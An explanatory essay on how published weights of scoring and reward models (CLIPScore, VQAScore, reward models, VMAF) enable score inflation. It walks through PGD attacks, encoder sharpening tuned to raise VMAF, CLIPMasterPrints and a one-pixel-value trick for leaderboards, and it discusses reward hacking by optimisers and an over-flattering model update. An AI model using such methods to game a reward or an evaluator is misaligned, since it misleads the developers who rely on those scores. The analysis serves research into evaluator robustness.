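# Security risks of publishing the weights of evaluation and reward models

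## How scoring models work and what their published weights reveal

A scoring model is a trained neural network whose output people use as a grade. Some scoring models rate how well a ​picture matches a caption, and others rate how well a draft answer responds to a question. Developers of image generators, video software and chatbots use these scores because the alternative is paying people to judge the outputs, which *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) describes as expensive and hard to reproduce. Annotators needed two months to produce the 136,892 compared pairs for *ImageReward* (2023), a model that predicts which generated pictures people will prefer. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced an automatic measure of image-text match, also called CLIPScore, and reports that it processes roughly 4,000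 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card.

Many scoring models are open-weight, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines as having weights that anyone can freely download. Weights are the parameters that determine how a model generates its outputs. Open weights help researchers check and reproduce each other's results, but they also make the scoring model available to anyone seeking score inflation, which is a rise in the score without a matching rise in the quality of the work.

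Scores have three main uses. Leaderboards use them to rank competing systems. *ImageReward*, for example, ranks text-to-image generators by human votes and by automatic scores. Filters use them to decide what to keep. An image service can block pictures that score as unsafe, a lab can drop weak training examples, and *GenAI-Bench* (2024) describes generating three to nine images per prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. In training, the score serves as a reward, and the generator is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If an input fools the scoring model, a leaderboard ranking will be wrong or a filter will let a bad picture through, but a generator in training can learn the error and repeat it in later outputs.

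### From an input to a number

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding (512 of them in the version Hessel and colleagues used). Training pushed the embeddings of a picture and its true caption to point the same way, and those of mismatched pairs to point apart. The cosine similarity of two embeddings measures this: 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles. CLIPScore is then

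CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine similarity, 0)

The factor of 2.5 only rescales the score. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine and rarely saw one much above 0.4, so they used the factor to stretch the usual range to about 0 to 1. The formula still allows cosines up to 1, so an image built to raise the score has room to go well above the usual range.

CLIP is weak on word order. It tends to confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". On Winoground, a test built from pairs of captions that need this kind of care, CLIPScore matched both pictures and both captions correctly in 7.8 per cent of cases, where guessing would manage 16.7 and people managed 85.5. Lin and colleagues proposed VQAScore as a replacement. It uses a visual question-answering model, one that takes a picture and a question about it and produces an answer. The method puts the caption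 into a template, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no", and the score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

A related score in *T2I-CompBench++* (2023) uses BLIP, another public image-and-language model, with one question per object. For "a green bench and a red car", the score multiplies the probabilities from separate questions about the bench and the car, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. All of these scores need the probability of an answer as well as the answer itself, and a downloaded model always provides both. Other judges prompt a model to write out a rating instead of using probabilities.

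A reward model is a scoring model trained on human preferences and used to train or select another model's outputs. The usual construction, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lays it out, takes a language model and adds one small linear layer on top of its last internal state, so that a prompt and a response go in and a single number r comes out. The training data are pairs of responses in which a person, or sometimes another model, has marked the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula linking the two:

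P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The prediction depends only on the difference r_A − r_B. If A leads by 2 points, the model predicts that people will pick A about 88 per cent of the time, whether the scores are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101. The scale has no natural ceiling. ImageReward, which starts from BLIP, and PickScore, which starts from CLIP, apply the same idea to pictures.

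The open models also perform well against closed ones. In Malik and colleagues' comparison, a downloadable reward model with 8 billion parameters scored highest, at 84.1, ahead of two closed models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (76.5).

### Overoptimisation

Even an honest user can push a score too hard. Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy score so far that the true quality behind it stops rising or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a trick that avoided paying human raters. They appointed one large reward model as the "gold" standard, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against the small ones, and watched what happened to the gold score. It went up and then came down. When they generated n answers and kept the one the small model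 scored highest (best-of-n sampling), the gold score followed

gold score = d(a − b·d)

where a and b are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs have drifted from the original model's. The curve peaks at d = a/2b. By d = a/b the whole gain has gone.

Part of the reason is selection bias. If the proxy equals true quality plus noise, the top-scoring answers are partly good and partly lucky, and stronger selection picks luckier answers. However, Gao and colleagues showed that such noise, if well-behaved, can slow the rise in true quality but not reverse it. They did see a reversal, so the small models must have had a worse flaw than random error, such as regions where the score is systematically wrong.

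More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. Past K ≈ log M, extra optimisation adds no gain and risks harm. If this relationship holds exactly, doubling the best achievable gain means raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, which nobody can afford. Developers commonly limit optimisation by penalising divergence, as OpenAI did in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). In Gao and colleagues' experiments, that penalty worked about as well as stopping early.

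None of this requires the weights. Best-of-n sampling uses only the scores. So when a score goes wrong in practice, one has to ask how much of the failure came from the published weights and how much would have come from anyone optimizing against the score without them.

### What the download adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access to a model into levels. Black-box access lets a user send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access adds everything else: the weights, the activations (the intermediate values inside the network), the gradients, and the ability to retrain the model. A gradient lists, for each number in the input, how much the score would change if that number rose slightly. The paper argues that auditors need white-box access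 because it allows stronger and more efficient attacks, which anyone else with that access could also use.

A paid interface usually gives black-box or grey-box access, and the provider charges for queries, limits their rate and logs them. A user who downloads the scorer avoids all three. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out that the developer of an open model does not by default observe anyone running it. If a leaderboard grades with a public model, a contestant can run the same file with the same settings and learn their score almost exactly before submitting.

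Anyone who downloads open weights can also modify them and pass them on, and no one can recall them, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) stress in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They point out that OpenAI reverted to the previous version of GPT-4o when an April 2025 update made it excessively flattering, but can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can publish a repaired version, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the repair works only for users who choose to adopt it. I expect this problem to be worse than average for scoring models, because a new version's scores can't be compared with old ones, which gives every leaderboard a reason to keep the old version.

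These levels of access allow three kinds of attack. A white-box attack uses the target's parameters and gradients. A black-box attack uses only the target's outputs, or nothing from the target at all. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the input on one model, the surrogate, and uses it against another, hoping both share the flaw. Black-box attacks are more common in the literature. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies, of which 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, and the rest are grey-box or mixed.

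*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) provides an early measurement of how much access to a model's weights helps an attacker. It tested an image classifier trained to resist attack. White-box attacks, which use the weights, cut the classifier's accuracy on a standard set of small photographs to 46 per cent, while black-box and transfer attacks left it at 64 per cent. This 18-point gap comes from a single hardened classifier, so it is weak evidence about scorers that have not been hardened.

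### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box method on images is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker first sets a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most eight levels, about 3 per cent of the range. Then the attacker repeats one update:

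xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ s(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, s is the score, and ∇ₓ s is the gradient of the score with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction for each value, up or down. The step size α is small. The projection Π keeps every value within the budget ε of the original by clipping any that goes further. Mądry and colleagues wrote the update to raise a classifier's error. Here the score replaces the error, and the update is otherwise the same. A minus sign in front of α lowers the score. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, use 100 such steps with a budget of 8/255.

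Mądry and colleagues restarted gradient ascent from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar scores. This result wasn't obvious in advance, because a deep network's score can have many local maxima and a run could get stuck at a low one. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better.

### Why an aligned change beats a random one

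The effect of knowing the weights is easiest to see in a model simple enough to work through by hand. The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014).

Suppose the score is linear: s = w·x, meaning that each pixel value xᵢ gets multiplied by a weight wᵢ and the model adds up the results. The attacker may change each value by at most ε. Someone who knows the weights raises every value whose weight is positive and lowers every value whose weight is negative. Each change then adds ε|wᵢ|, and the total gain is

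ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If someone who doesn't know the weights chooses the signs at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The effect is zero on average, and its typical size in either direction is about ε times the Euclidean length of w, √(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

If all n weights have the same size m, changing every input value by ε shifts the score by εmn when the changes are aligned with the weights and by about εm√n when they are random, so the ratio is √n. A colour image of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688 values, which gives a ratio of about 582. If a random pattern shifts the score by 0.01, an aligned pattern that is no more visible shifts it by 5.8. The ratio is smaller when the weights are unequal, falling to about 464 if they follow a bell curve and to 1 if a single value carries all the weight.

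Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same gap between random and aligned changes in real networks. An ordinary network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of their attacked images. Training it on images with random noise of the same size barely helped, as the error rate was still 86.2 per cent in the better of two versions. Training on attacked images cut the error rate to 17.9 per cent.

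A black-box attacker can recover the weights of a linear score by changing one input value at a time and recording how the score changes. For this image, that takes 338,689 queries, or about 85 minutes on a local copy running at the speed reported for CLIPScore. A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker would have to estimate it again at each step. With this method, 100 steps of PGD would take nearly six days locally, or about 34 million logged requests over a paid interface. Other black-box methods need fewer queries. But an attacker who has the weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass using backpropagation, the same procedure that trains networks.

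The linear model is only an approximation, because real networks are non-linear. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along the attack direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption behind Goodfellow's explanation. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) had already proposed a different explanation, while acknowledging that the linear one was generally accepted. Mądry and colleagues also found that the best perturbations moved away from the initial gradient as the allowed perturbation size grew, which is why PGD recomputes the gradient at every step. Some scores also have a ceiling. A VQAScore is a probability, so a score of 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05 whatever the weights are. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so a gradient can suggest which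 words to swap, but the attacker still has to try them. The figure of 582 therefore explains why aligned changes are so much stronger than noise, but doesn't predict how far any real score will move.

### Who would want to

The most obvious attacker is a developer who wants a higher leaderboard rank. In Wang and colleagues' threat model, this developer controls only the submitted image. They can't change the caption, question template or scoring rule, but they can see all three because leaderboards publish their methods for fairness. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a safety filter is in much the same position.

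A rival might instead want to lower someone else's score. The mathematics is the same, but the attack is harder to carry out because the rival has to get an altered version of another team's output to the grader. Another attacker could tamper with the scoring model itself, which requires no access to the outputs. This attacker republishes the altered model under a plausible name and waits for people to grade with it.

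The last case involves no ill intent. A model in training, or the optimiser around it, can find a flaw in the scorer simply because exploiting it raises the score. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) improves generated pictures by computing the gradient of several public scores, passing it back through the image generator, and adjusting the random noise from which the picture starts. It includes safeguards meant to keep the noise close to what the generator expects. But it still climbs the gradient of public scorers, as an attacker running PGD does, and it lists reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed score, among the risks of such methods.

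## VMAF: a public video quality model that encoders learned to exploit

The longest-running practical case of score inflation against a public scoring model comes from video compression. An encoder shrinks a video by discarding detail, and its developers need to know how much worse the result looks. Netflix built VMAF (Video Multi-method Assessment Fusion) to measure this and open-sourced it in 2016. VMAF compares a processed video with its original, frame by frame, and predicts how good the copy looks to people on a scale from 0 to 100. It is much simpler than CLIP. Fixed formulas compute a handful of features for each frame, and a support vector regression, a simple model that Netflix trained on ratings from human viewers, combines them into a score.

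VMAF became a common measure of video quality well outside Netflix. The repository page for Netflix's *VMAF* lists it as a filter in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, and as the standard metrics software in the common test conditions of the Alliance for Open Media, the industry group behind the AV1 video format. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) call it a de facto standard for evaluating and optimising encoders in *VMAF v1*.

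Developers then noticed that some ordinary picture adjustments raised the score. Two of these were sharpening, which exaggerates edges, and histogram equalisation, which spreads out brightness levels to increase contrast. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 paper which found that these two adjustments could raise VMAF by 5 to 6 per cent, and reports much larger gains from its own experiments.

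### How a processed frame can beat its original

In *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, Li (2020) of Netflix traced the effect to two of VMAF's features, VIF and DLM. Both can exceed 1, the value they give to a perfect copy.

VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's information survives processing. In each small patch, it treats the processed picture as the original multiplied by a gain g, plus some noise. The gain is the covariance of the two patches divided by the variance of the original patch. For a single patch the feature is

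VIF = log₂(1 + g²S / (V + N)) / log₂(1 + S / N)

where S is the strength of the detail in the original, V is the noise that processing added, and N is a fixed amount of noise standing for the limits of human vision. (The real feature sums the top and the bottom over all patches before dividing, and VMAF computes it at four scales, from fine to coarse.) Compression blurs, so g falls below 1 and V rises above 0, and both lower the result. An exact copy has g = 1 and V = 0, which gives exactly 1. But if someone multiplies the contrast of the whole picture by 1.5, then g = 1.5 and V is still 0. With S ten times N, the patch scores 1.32.

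DLM (the detail loss metric) rewards added contrast through a different mechanism. It splits each picture into wavelet coefficients, which measure the vertical, horizontal and diagonal detail at each spot. It normally caps each coefficient of the processed picture at the size of the original one, so that extra detail doesn't raise the score. But if the ratio of vertical to horizontal detail at a spot stays nearly the same, to within one degree when expressed as an angle, DLM treats the change as contrast enhancement and counts the larger coefficient in full.

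Suppose a spot has vertical detail of 4 and horizontal detail of 3. Raising the contrast by 50% turns these into 6 and 4.5. The angle doesn't change, so the exception applies and DLM counts the vertical detail as 6. If noise had raised only the vertical value to 6, the angle would have changed by about ten degrees and DLM would have counted it as 4.

The designers of both features wanted to recognise that more contrast can look better, and neither feature has a bug in the usual sense. But Li concedes that VMAF keeps rewarding these operations even when people overdo them.

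Li measured the effect on the first frame of Akiyo, a small standard test clip, with the usual cut-off at 100 switched off. The original frame compared with itself scored 97.4, since the regression doesn't give exactly 100 to a perfect copy. The sharpened frame scored 112.0 and the histogram-equalised frame scored 144.0. With the cut-off on, both altered frames would have scored 100, still higher than the original.

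Equalisation raised VIF above 1 at every scale and DLM to 1.17. Sharpening raised DLM to 1.07 but left VIF below 1 at every scale, and as low as 0.76 at the finest, so its 14.6-point gain seems to have come through DLM's contrast exception.

### An encoder that searches for a higher score

Developers soon built the trick into encoders. Google added a VMAF tuning mode to libaom, an open-source AV1 encoder. The source code, published by the Alliance for Open Media (2019), shows how the mode prepares a frame. It blurs a copy, subtracts the blurred copy from the frame to isolate fine detail, and adds a multiple of that detail back:

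sharpened = source + amount × (source − blurred)

The encoder then runs VMAF on the sharpened frame, raises the sharpening amount by 0.05 and tries again. It stops when the adjusted score stops rising, or after 20 steps. Later frames start from the amount that worked before and search up or down from there. The adjusted score is the number of VMAF points above 97.42773, the score of Li's untouched frame, scaled down as the sharpened frame's variance grows. This adjustment discourages very heavy sharpening, but the encoder still chooses the amount by trying to raise its score from a public model.

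On Li's test frame, libaom scored 95.1 in its ordinary mode and 104.8 with VMAF tuning on, 7 points higher than the uncompressed original. Li used the same quality setting for both encodes but gives no file sizes, so the comparison doesn't show how many bits the tuned version used. Siniukov and colleagues cite results from the mode's developers, who did control for size. Sharpening and related preprocessing let the encoder reach the same VMAF score with 37.91 per cent fewer bits, while using VMAF only to decide where to allocate bits saved 4.69 per cent. Most of the apparent compression gain therefore came from changing the picture before compressing it.

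All of this was done openly, and it was not obviously dishonest. The mode has VMAF in its name, and Li wrote that Netflix respected the effort. But sharpening makes it harder for a buyer to tell which encoder compresses better. The vendor of a closed-source encoder can have it sharpen the input without disclosing this, and the higher VMAF score then looks like better compression.

### The "no enhancement gain" repair

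Li responded with a second version of the model, VMAF NEG (for "no enhancement gain"), which changes both features. In VIF, it caps g at 1. In DLM, it removes the benefit of the contrast exception, so a coefficient can't count for more than it did in the original. Users can set a limit above 1 to allow some enhancement.

The table gives Li's scores for the same frame under both versions.

| Frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
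|---|---|---|
| Untouched original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram-equalised | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed by libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed by libaom with VMAF tuning | 104.8 | 87.7 |

NEG reverses the ranking of the two encodes. Ordinary libaom loses 1.7 points and the tuned version loses 17.1, which puts the tuned version 5.7 points behind. These scores come from one frame of one clip, so they don't show how large the reversal usually is, but its direction follows from the formulas. To check that NEG still worked in normal use, Li tested it on two collections of compressed videos with human ratings. NEG agreed with the ratings about as well as VMAF did, and its scores were typically 1 to 3 points lower.

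Netflix released NEG in July 2020 as an option alongside the old model. Streaming Learning Center's *Netflix Addresses VMAF Hackability with New Model* explained that anyone who wanted it had to download new software and select the new model file. Most people running comparisons had no reason to switch. In 2026, Fora Soft, a video software company, still described the original version, 0.6.1, as the long-standing default.

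Encoder developers also adapted to the repair. The commit log for libaom, the Alliance for Open Media's encoder, includes a change titled "Add tune=vmaf_neg mode", and the code contains a sharpening step for that mode too.

### Larger gains, and gains against NEG

Siniukov and colleagues, at Moscow State University, tested how far simple preprocessing could raise both scores. They collected 618 full-HD videos and tried sharpening, several kinds of contrast adjustment, and tone mapping, which compresses the range from dark to bright. For methods with adjustable settings, they used a genetic algorithm to search for the combination with the highest VMAF.

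The best method was CLAHE, a form of histogram equalisation that works region by region and limits how far contrast can rise. It raised VMAF by a median of 50.2 per cent, and by 218.8 per cent on the most extreme video. An untouched copy scores close to 100, so gains of that size can only appear when the cut-off at 100 is removed. In a published comparison with the cut-off on, an attacker can gain only the difference between the compressed video's score and 100. The gains survived compression with the x265 encoder at five bitrates and were generally larger at high bitrates.

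NEG was much more resistant but could still be exploited. A combination of sharpening and gamma correction, which brightens or darkens the midtones, raised NEG scores by 5.9 per cent on average and by up to 23.6 per cent. The gain exceeded 5 per cent in 15 of 22 videos.

NEG's score rose even though its features can't exceed 1, probably because the team measured these gains after compression. If compression shrinks the local contrast to 0.9 of the original, raising contrast by a tenth beforehand brings it back to 0.99, which is under the cap. NEG prevents a processed video from scoring higher than its original, but preprocessing can still raise the score by offsetting the contrast lost to compression.

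### When viewers like the change

The main objection to calling all this an attack is that enhancement can make a video look better. A streaming service that carefully sharpens a soft picture may please its customers, in which case the higher score is accurate. Li accepts this point.

Siniukov and colleagues showed 114 online participants pairs of images from six videos and asked which looked better. They compared the originals with five processed versions whose VMAF scores were 46 per cent higher on average. Viewers mildly preferred the originals, which won 58.3 per cent of their comparisons despite their lower VMAF scores. The team interprets this as meaning that people could mostly not tell the difference, which is a little generous. If the 1,584 answers were spread evenly over the pairs, about 528 involved an original, and 58.3 per cent is nearly four standard errors above an even split.

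Viewers ranked a tone-mapping method above everything else, including the originals, and it also raised VMAF, so the score at least moved in the right direction. But CLAHE raised VMAF nearly twice as much on the same videos and ranked lower, so the size of the gain was a poor guide to what people liked. Viewers ranked the combination of gamma correction and sharpening last, though it had done best against NEG. The team may have tuned it differently for the two tests.

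Whether a pleasing change should count also depends on the service. Netflix distributes films whose makers chose how they should look. In an interview on The VideoVerse, Li described preserving creative intent as an aim and gave film grain as an example. Under that standard, a viewer's preference for a more vivid picture doesn't matter, because the service has altered the film. A service carrying home videos might reasonably count the change as an improvement. Some developers report scores from both VMAF and NEG. *Deep Perceptual Preprocessing* (Chadha, 2021) used both to evaluate a learned filter that runs before the encoder. A large gap between the two scores suggests that much of the benefit comes from enhancement.

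### What a filter can do without the model

How much publishing VMAF helped people exploit it depended on the method. Plain histogram equalisation has no settings to tune and needs no access to VMAF, so keeping the model private would not have stopped anyone from using this method. In Siniukov and colleagues' tests, it raised the VMAF score by at least 37.9 per cent on a quarter of the videos.

Both the genetic algorithm and libaom's sharpening search treat VMAF as a black box, so they need to run the model many times but don't need to see its internals. Downloading the model helps because users can run it on their own computers as often as they need. A two-hour film at 24 frames a second has 172,800 frames, so a search of up to 20 steps per frame could need about 3.5 million evaluations. A paid service could set a lower limit.

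A developer can also do the search once and ship the result. SVT-AV1, another open-source AV1 encoder, added a VMAF mode of this kind in 2026. *Add and optimize TUNE-VMAF mode*, by Khalilkhemakhem and PDX-Runner, describes a sharpening filter that raises VMAF without running the model during encoding. The filter sets its strength from the texture of the frame and how heavily the encoder is compressing, and it sharpens noisy frames less. The release notes in AOMediaCodec's *SVT-AV1 v4.2.0* (2026) give a target of about 15 per cent fewer bits at the same VMAF score, with minimal loss on PSNR, a traditional measure of pixel error. That is well below libaom's 37.91 per cent, but the two figures come from different encoders with different limits on how much they may alter the picture. The developers still needed VMAF to test their filter, but far less often than libaom does, so a service that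 rationed queries might have been enough.

### Training against the gradient

The strongest use of the published model is white-box, with access to its gradients. Netflix's software computes a score but doesn't supply them. Because the formulas and the trained regression are public, Aistov and Koroteev could rebuild VMAF and NEG with gradients in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training neural networks. Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) used this copy in *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG* to test what happens when a neural network trains directly on NEG, the repaired score.

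They took three image codecs made of neural networks. Each has an encoder that compresses a picture and a decoder that reconstructs it. The team retrained either the encoder or the decoder to raise NEG and then measured PSNR, where higher means closer to the original. Retraining the decoders gave these results:

| Codec | NEG before | NEG after | PSNR before (dB) | PSNR after (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
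| Cheng2020 | 79.8 | 85.1 | 31.55 | 13.86 |
| Mbt2018 | 78.8 | 82.0 | 31.68 | 20.91 |
| TCM | 87.2 | 89.9 | 35.20 | 13.61 |

For the first codec, the fall in PSNR means the typical error per colour value grew from about 7 levels out of 255 to about 52, while NEG rose by 5 points. The damage was visible as horizontal lines and ringing across the pictures from one decoder, and as fine checkerboard patterns from the other two. Retraining the encoders did less harm, lowering PSNR by 1.7 to 3.3 decibels. An encoder's output has to pass through a fixed decoder, which probably limits the patterns it can produce.

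When the team retrained only the last block of the Cheng2020 decoder, which holds about 10,000 parameters, PSNR still fell by 8 decibels after a single pass through the training data.

Some other quality metrics can be optimised directly without failing in this way. Fingscheidt and colleagues also trained the decoders on MS-SSIM alone, an older metric that compares the structure of two pictures at several scales. Compared with training on pixel error, this lowered PSNR by less than 0.2 decibels. NEG stayed within half a point for two of the codecs and rose by 0.75 for the third. VMAF and MS-SSIM are both public, and the optimiser had gradients for both, so the difference must come from the metrics themselves. Publication alone therefore doesn't determine how badly a metric fails under optimisation.

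Training on several metrics together fixed the problem. The team's loss adds up file size, pixel error, MS-SSIM and NEG, with adjustable weights on the last three. For decoders, the best overall mix gave 80 per cent of the weight to pixel error and 10 per cent each to MS-SSIM and NEG, but a much smaller weight on pixel error was enough to prevent the collapse. With 80 per cent of the weight on NEG and 10 per cent on pixel error, the Cheng2020 decoder kept a PSNR of 31.09 and reached a NEG score of 81.8. This method protects developers who want a good codec, but it can't stop someone who wants only a higher NEG score from leaving out the other terms.

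A developer can train against VMAF without a differentiable copy. Fingscheidt and colleagues describe earlier work in which Chen and colleagues trained a second network to imitate VMAF, used its gradients, and kept updating it as the codec changed. Lavrushkin and colleagues later retrained such an imitation on pictures that had fooled both it and the real VMAF, to make it harder to fool. These methods work without access to VMAF's internals, but they need many scored examples, which a developer with a differentiable copy doesn't have to collect.

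### VMAF v1

In June 2026 Netflix released VMAF v1, a new generation of models. Bampis and colleagues explain that the old version tended to favour higher resolutions at low bitrates, even when the compression artefacts were annoying to watch. They attribute this partly to DLM, which penalises lost detail but can miss distracting additions such as blockiness. The new version adds AIM, a measure of additive impairments. The inventors of DLM had designed the two measures to be used together, but VMAF had left AIM out.

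*VMAF v1*, thenote.app's summary of the Netflix announcement, reports that NEG, the 2020 repair, is on by default in the new models to preserve creative intent. Fora Soft also reports that v1 limits enhancement gain by default. Netflix's repository page announces the new models but doesn't mention the default. If the reports are right, the protection took six years to go from an option to the default setting. Netflix calibrated v1 to line up with the old scores, which weakens one reason for benchmarks to stay with the old version.

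AIM might also help against the gradient attack. The lines and checkerboards in Fingscheidt and colleagues' pictures are additions to the image, which DLM discards and AIM counts. This is a guess, because their experiments predate v1. A network trained on v1's gradients could well find some other flaw. The effect on plain sharpening is easier to predict. SVT-AV1 shipped its VMAF mode a month after v1 appeared. Turning that mode on should lower a v1 score if v1 caps the gain as NEG did on Li's test frame and the mode behaves like libaom's.

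## CLIP: images built to raise an image-text score

CLIPScore compares a picture with a caption and needs no original, so an attacker can submit any picture, whereas anyone who wants a higher VMAF score has to start from the video that VMAF uses as its reference. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) built single images that scored higher for the titles of ten famous artworks than the artworks themselves did.

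They called these images CLIPMasterPrints, after artificial fingerprints that fool scanners by matching many people's fingers. Each of the ten captions gave a title and an artist, such as "The Scream" by Edvard Munch. The attack looks for the image x that maximises

min( s(x, c₁), s(x, c₂), …, s(x, c₁₀) )

where s is the cosine similarity of the image and caption embeddings and c₁ to c₁₀ are the captions. At each step the attacker finds the caption with the lowest similarity and changes the image to raise that one. Maximising the average instead could produce an image that matches a few titles very well and the rest badly.

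The real artworks had similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles, and an image of plain noise had similarities of 0.12 to 0.18. The best CLIPMasterPrint reached 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles. That is a CLIPScore of about 1.35, well above the usual range of 0 to 1, while the artworks would average 0.73. If someone added the image to a picture library that uses CLIP for search, it would rank above the real artwork for all ten titles.

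### The gap between pictures and captions

CLIP's picture embeddings gather in one region and its caption embeddings in another, although training should in principle bring a picture and its caption to the same point. Researchers call this separation the modality gap, and it usually limits even well-matched pairs to a score of about 0.3. Freiberger and colleagues suspected that an unnatural image could lie closer to the captions than any real picture does.

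A short calculation shows when one image can match ten captions. Suppose n captions have an average cosine similarity of ρ with one another. The lowest of an image's n similarities can't exceed their average, and the average is highest when the image points along the mean of the captions. This gives a ceiling of

√( (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n )

If the ten caption embeddings were all at right angles to one another, ρ would be 0 and the ceiling would be 0.32, about what a real artwork scores. A lowest similarity of 0.54 requires ρ to be at least 0.21. The caption embeddings must therefore share a substantial common direction, and moving an image's embedding in that direction raises its similarity to all ten at once.

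The attack also raises scores for captions that the attacker never targeted, as we would expect if that explanation is right. The best image scored 0.24 for the caption "Random noise image", which was not one of the ten targeted captions, while no artwork scored above 0.18 for it. Freiberger and colleagues also attacked 25 labels from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. Across the other 975 labels, their best image outscored 87.3 per cent of the photographs that belonged to those labels. They attribute this to related meanings, since an image built for half the subtypes of "dog" scored nearly as well for the other half, but the two explanations could both be true.

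*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains why training leaves the gap open. CLIP's training loss only compares distances, so it is nearly zero once each picture is closer to its own caption than to any other caption, however far apart the pictures and captions are as groups. Before training, the two networks place pictures and captions in two tight, separate clusters. The first steps of training flatten both clusters along the line between them. After that, the gradient along this line vanishes, so the distance remains. Chowers and colleagues prove this under simplifying assumptions and check some of them on real models.

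### What the gradients were worth

Freiberger and colleagues made CLIPMasterPrints in three ways, one of which doesn't use the weights. The last column of the table gives the share of photographs in the 25 target classes that the image outscored in the ImageNet test.

| Method | Weights | Search for the ten titles | Similarity to the titles | Photographs outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps from a random image | Yes | 1,000 steps | 0.54–0.55 | 99.92% |
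| PGD from an existing picture | Yes | 1,000 steps | 0.45–0.49 | 99.76% |
| Evolutionary search | No | 18,000 rounds of about 31 images | 0.32–0.38 | 97.92% |

The evolutionary search uses the part of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, that turns 7,056 numbers into a picture. In each round it proposes about 31 sets of numbers, turns them into pictures, gets their CLIP similarities, and moves its next proposals towards the sets that scored highest. Searching 7,056 numbers instead of every pixel value makes the attack practical, but it still had to score about 558,000 images.

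A gradient step takes roughly as much computation as scoring three images. The search without weights therefore used nearly 190 times as much CLIP computation as the search with weights, and its final similarity was about 0.21 lower. It reached about 0.33 for nine of the ten titles, which is barely higher than the real artworks' scores and, to two decimal places, only equal to the score of Velázquez's *Las Meninas*.

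The gradients explain only part of this difference. The evolutionary search was also limited to images that Stable Diffusion's decoder can generate, while the gradient method could set every pixel freely. Freiberger and colleagues mention both handicaps, the lack of gradients and the restriction to the decoder's images. Running gradient steps through the same decoder would have separated their effects, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

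The gap also looks much smaller when the attacker cares about rank. In the ImageNet test, the search without weights outscored 97.92 per cent of the real photographs, two percentage points fewer than the best gradient method. It had to score about 1.4 million images, in 50,000 rounds of about 28. A paid service would notice that many requests, but someone with a downloaded copy could make them in private. For this attacker, the main benefit of the download was free queries, as it was for libaom's sharpening search.

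A leaderboard contestant can manipulate scores with far smaller image changes than a CLIPMasterPrint requires. In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan (2025) scored four image generators on 1,000 prompts. With one random seed, the generators' average scores ranged from 25.76 to 26.39, apparently on a scale of 100 times the cosine. They then made an invisible change to the top generator's pictures by adding 1 to every pixel value below 255. This changed a picture's score by 0.74 on average and by as much as 7.30.

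The changes were not noticeable by eye, but they moved the score by more than the gap between the best and worst of the four generators. This suggests a simple way to cheat. A contestant could score each picture with and without the added 1 and submit whichever version did better. If the score is equally likely to rise or fall, the average gain is half of 0.74, or 0.37 points, which would lift the last of the four generators to second place. The method needs two queries per picture and no knowledge of the weights.

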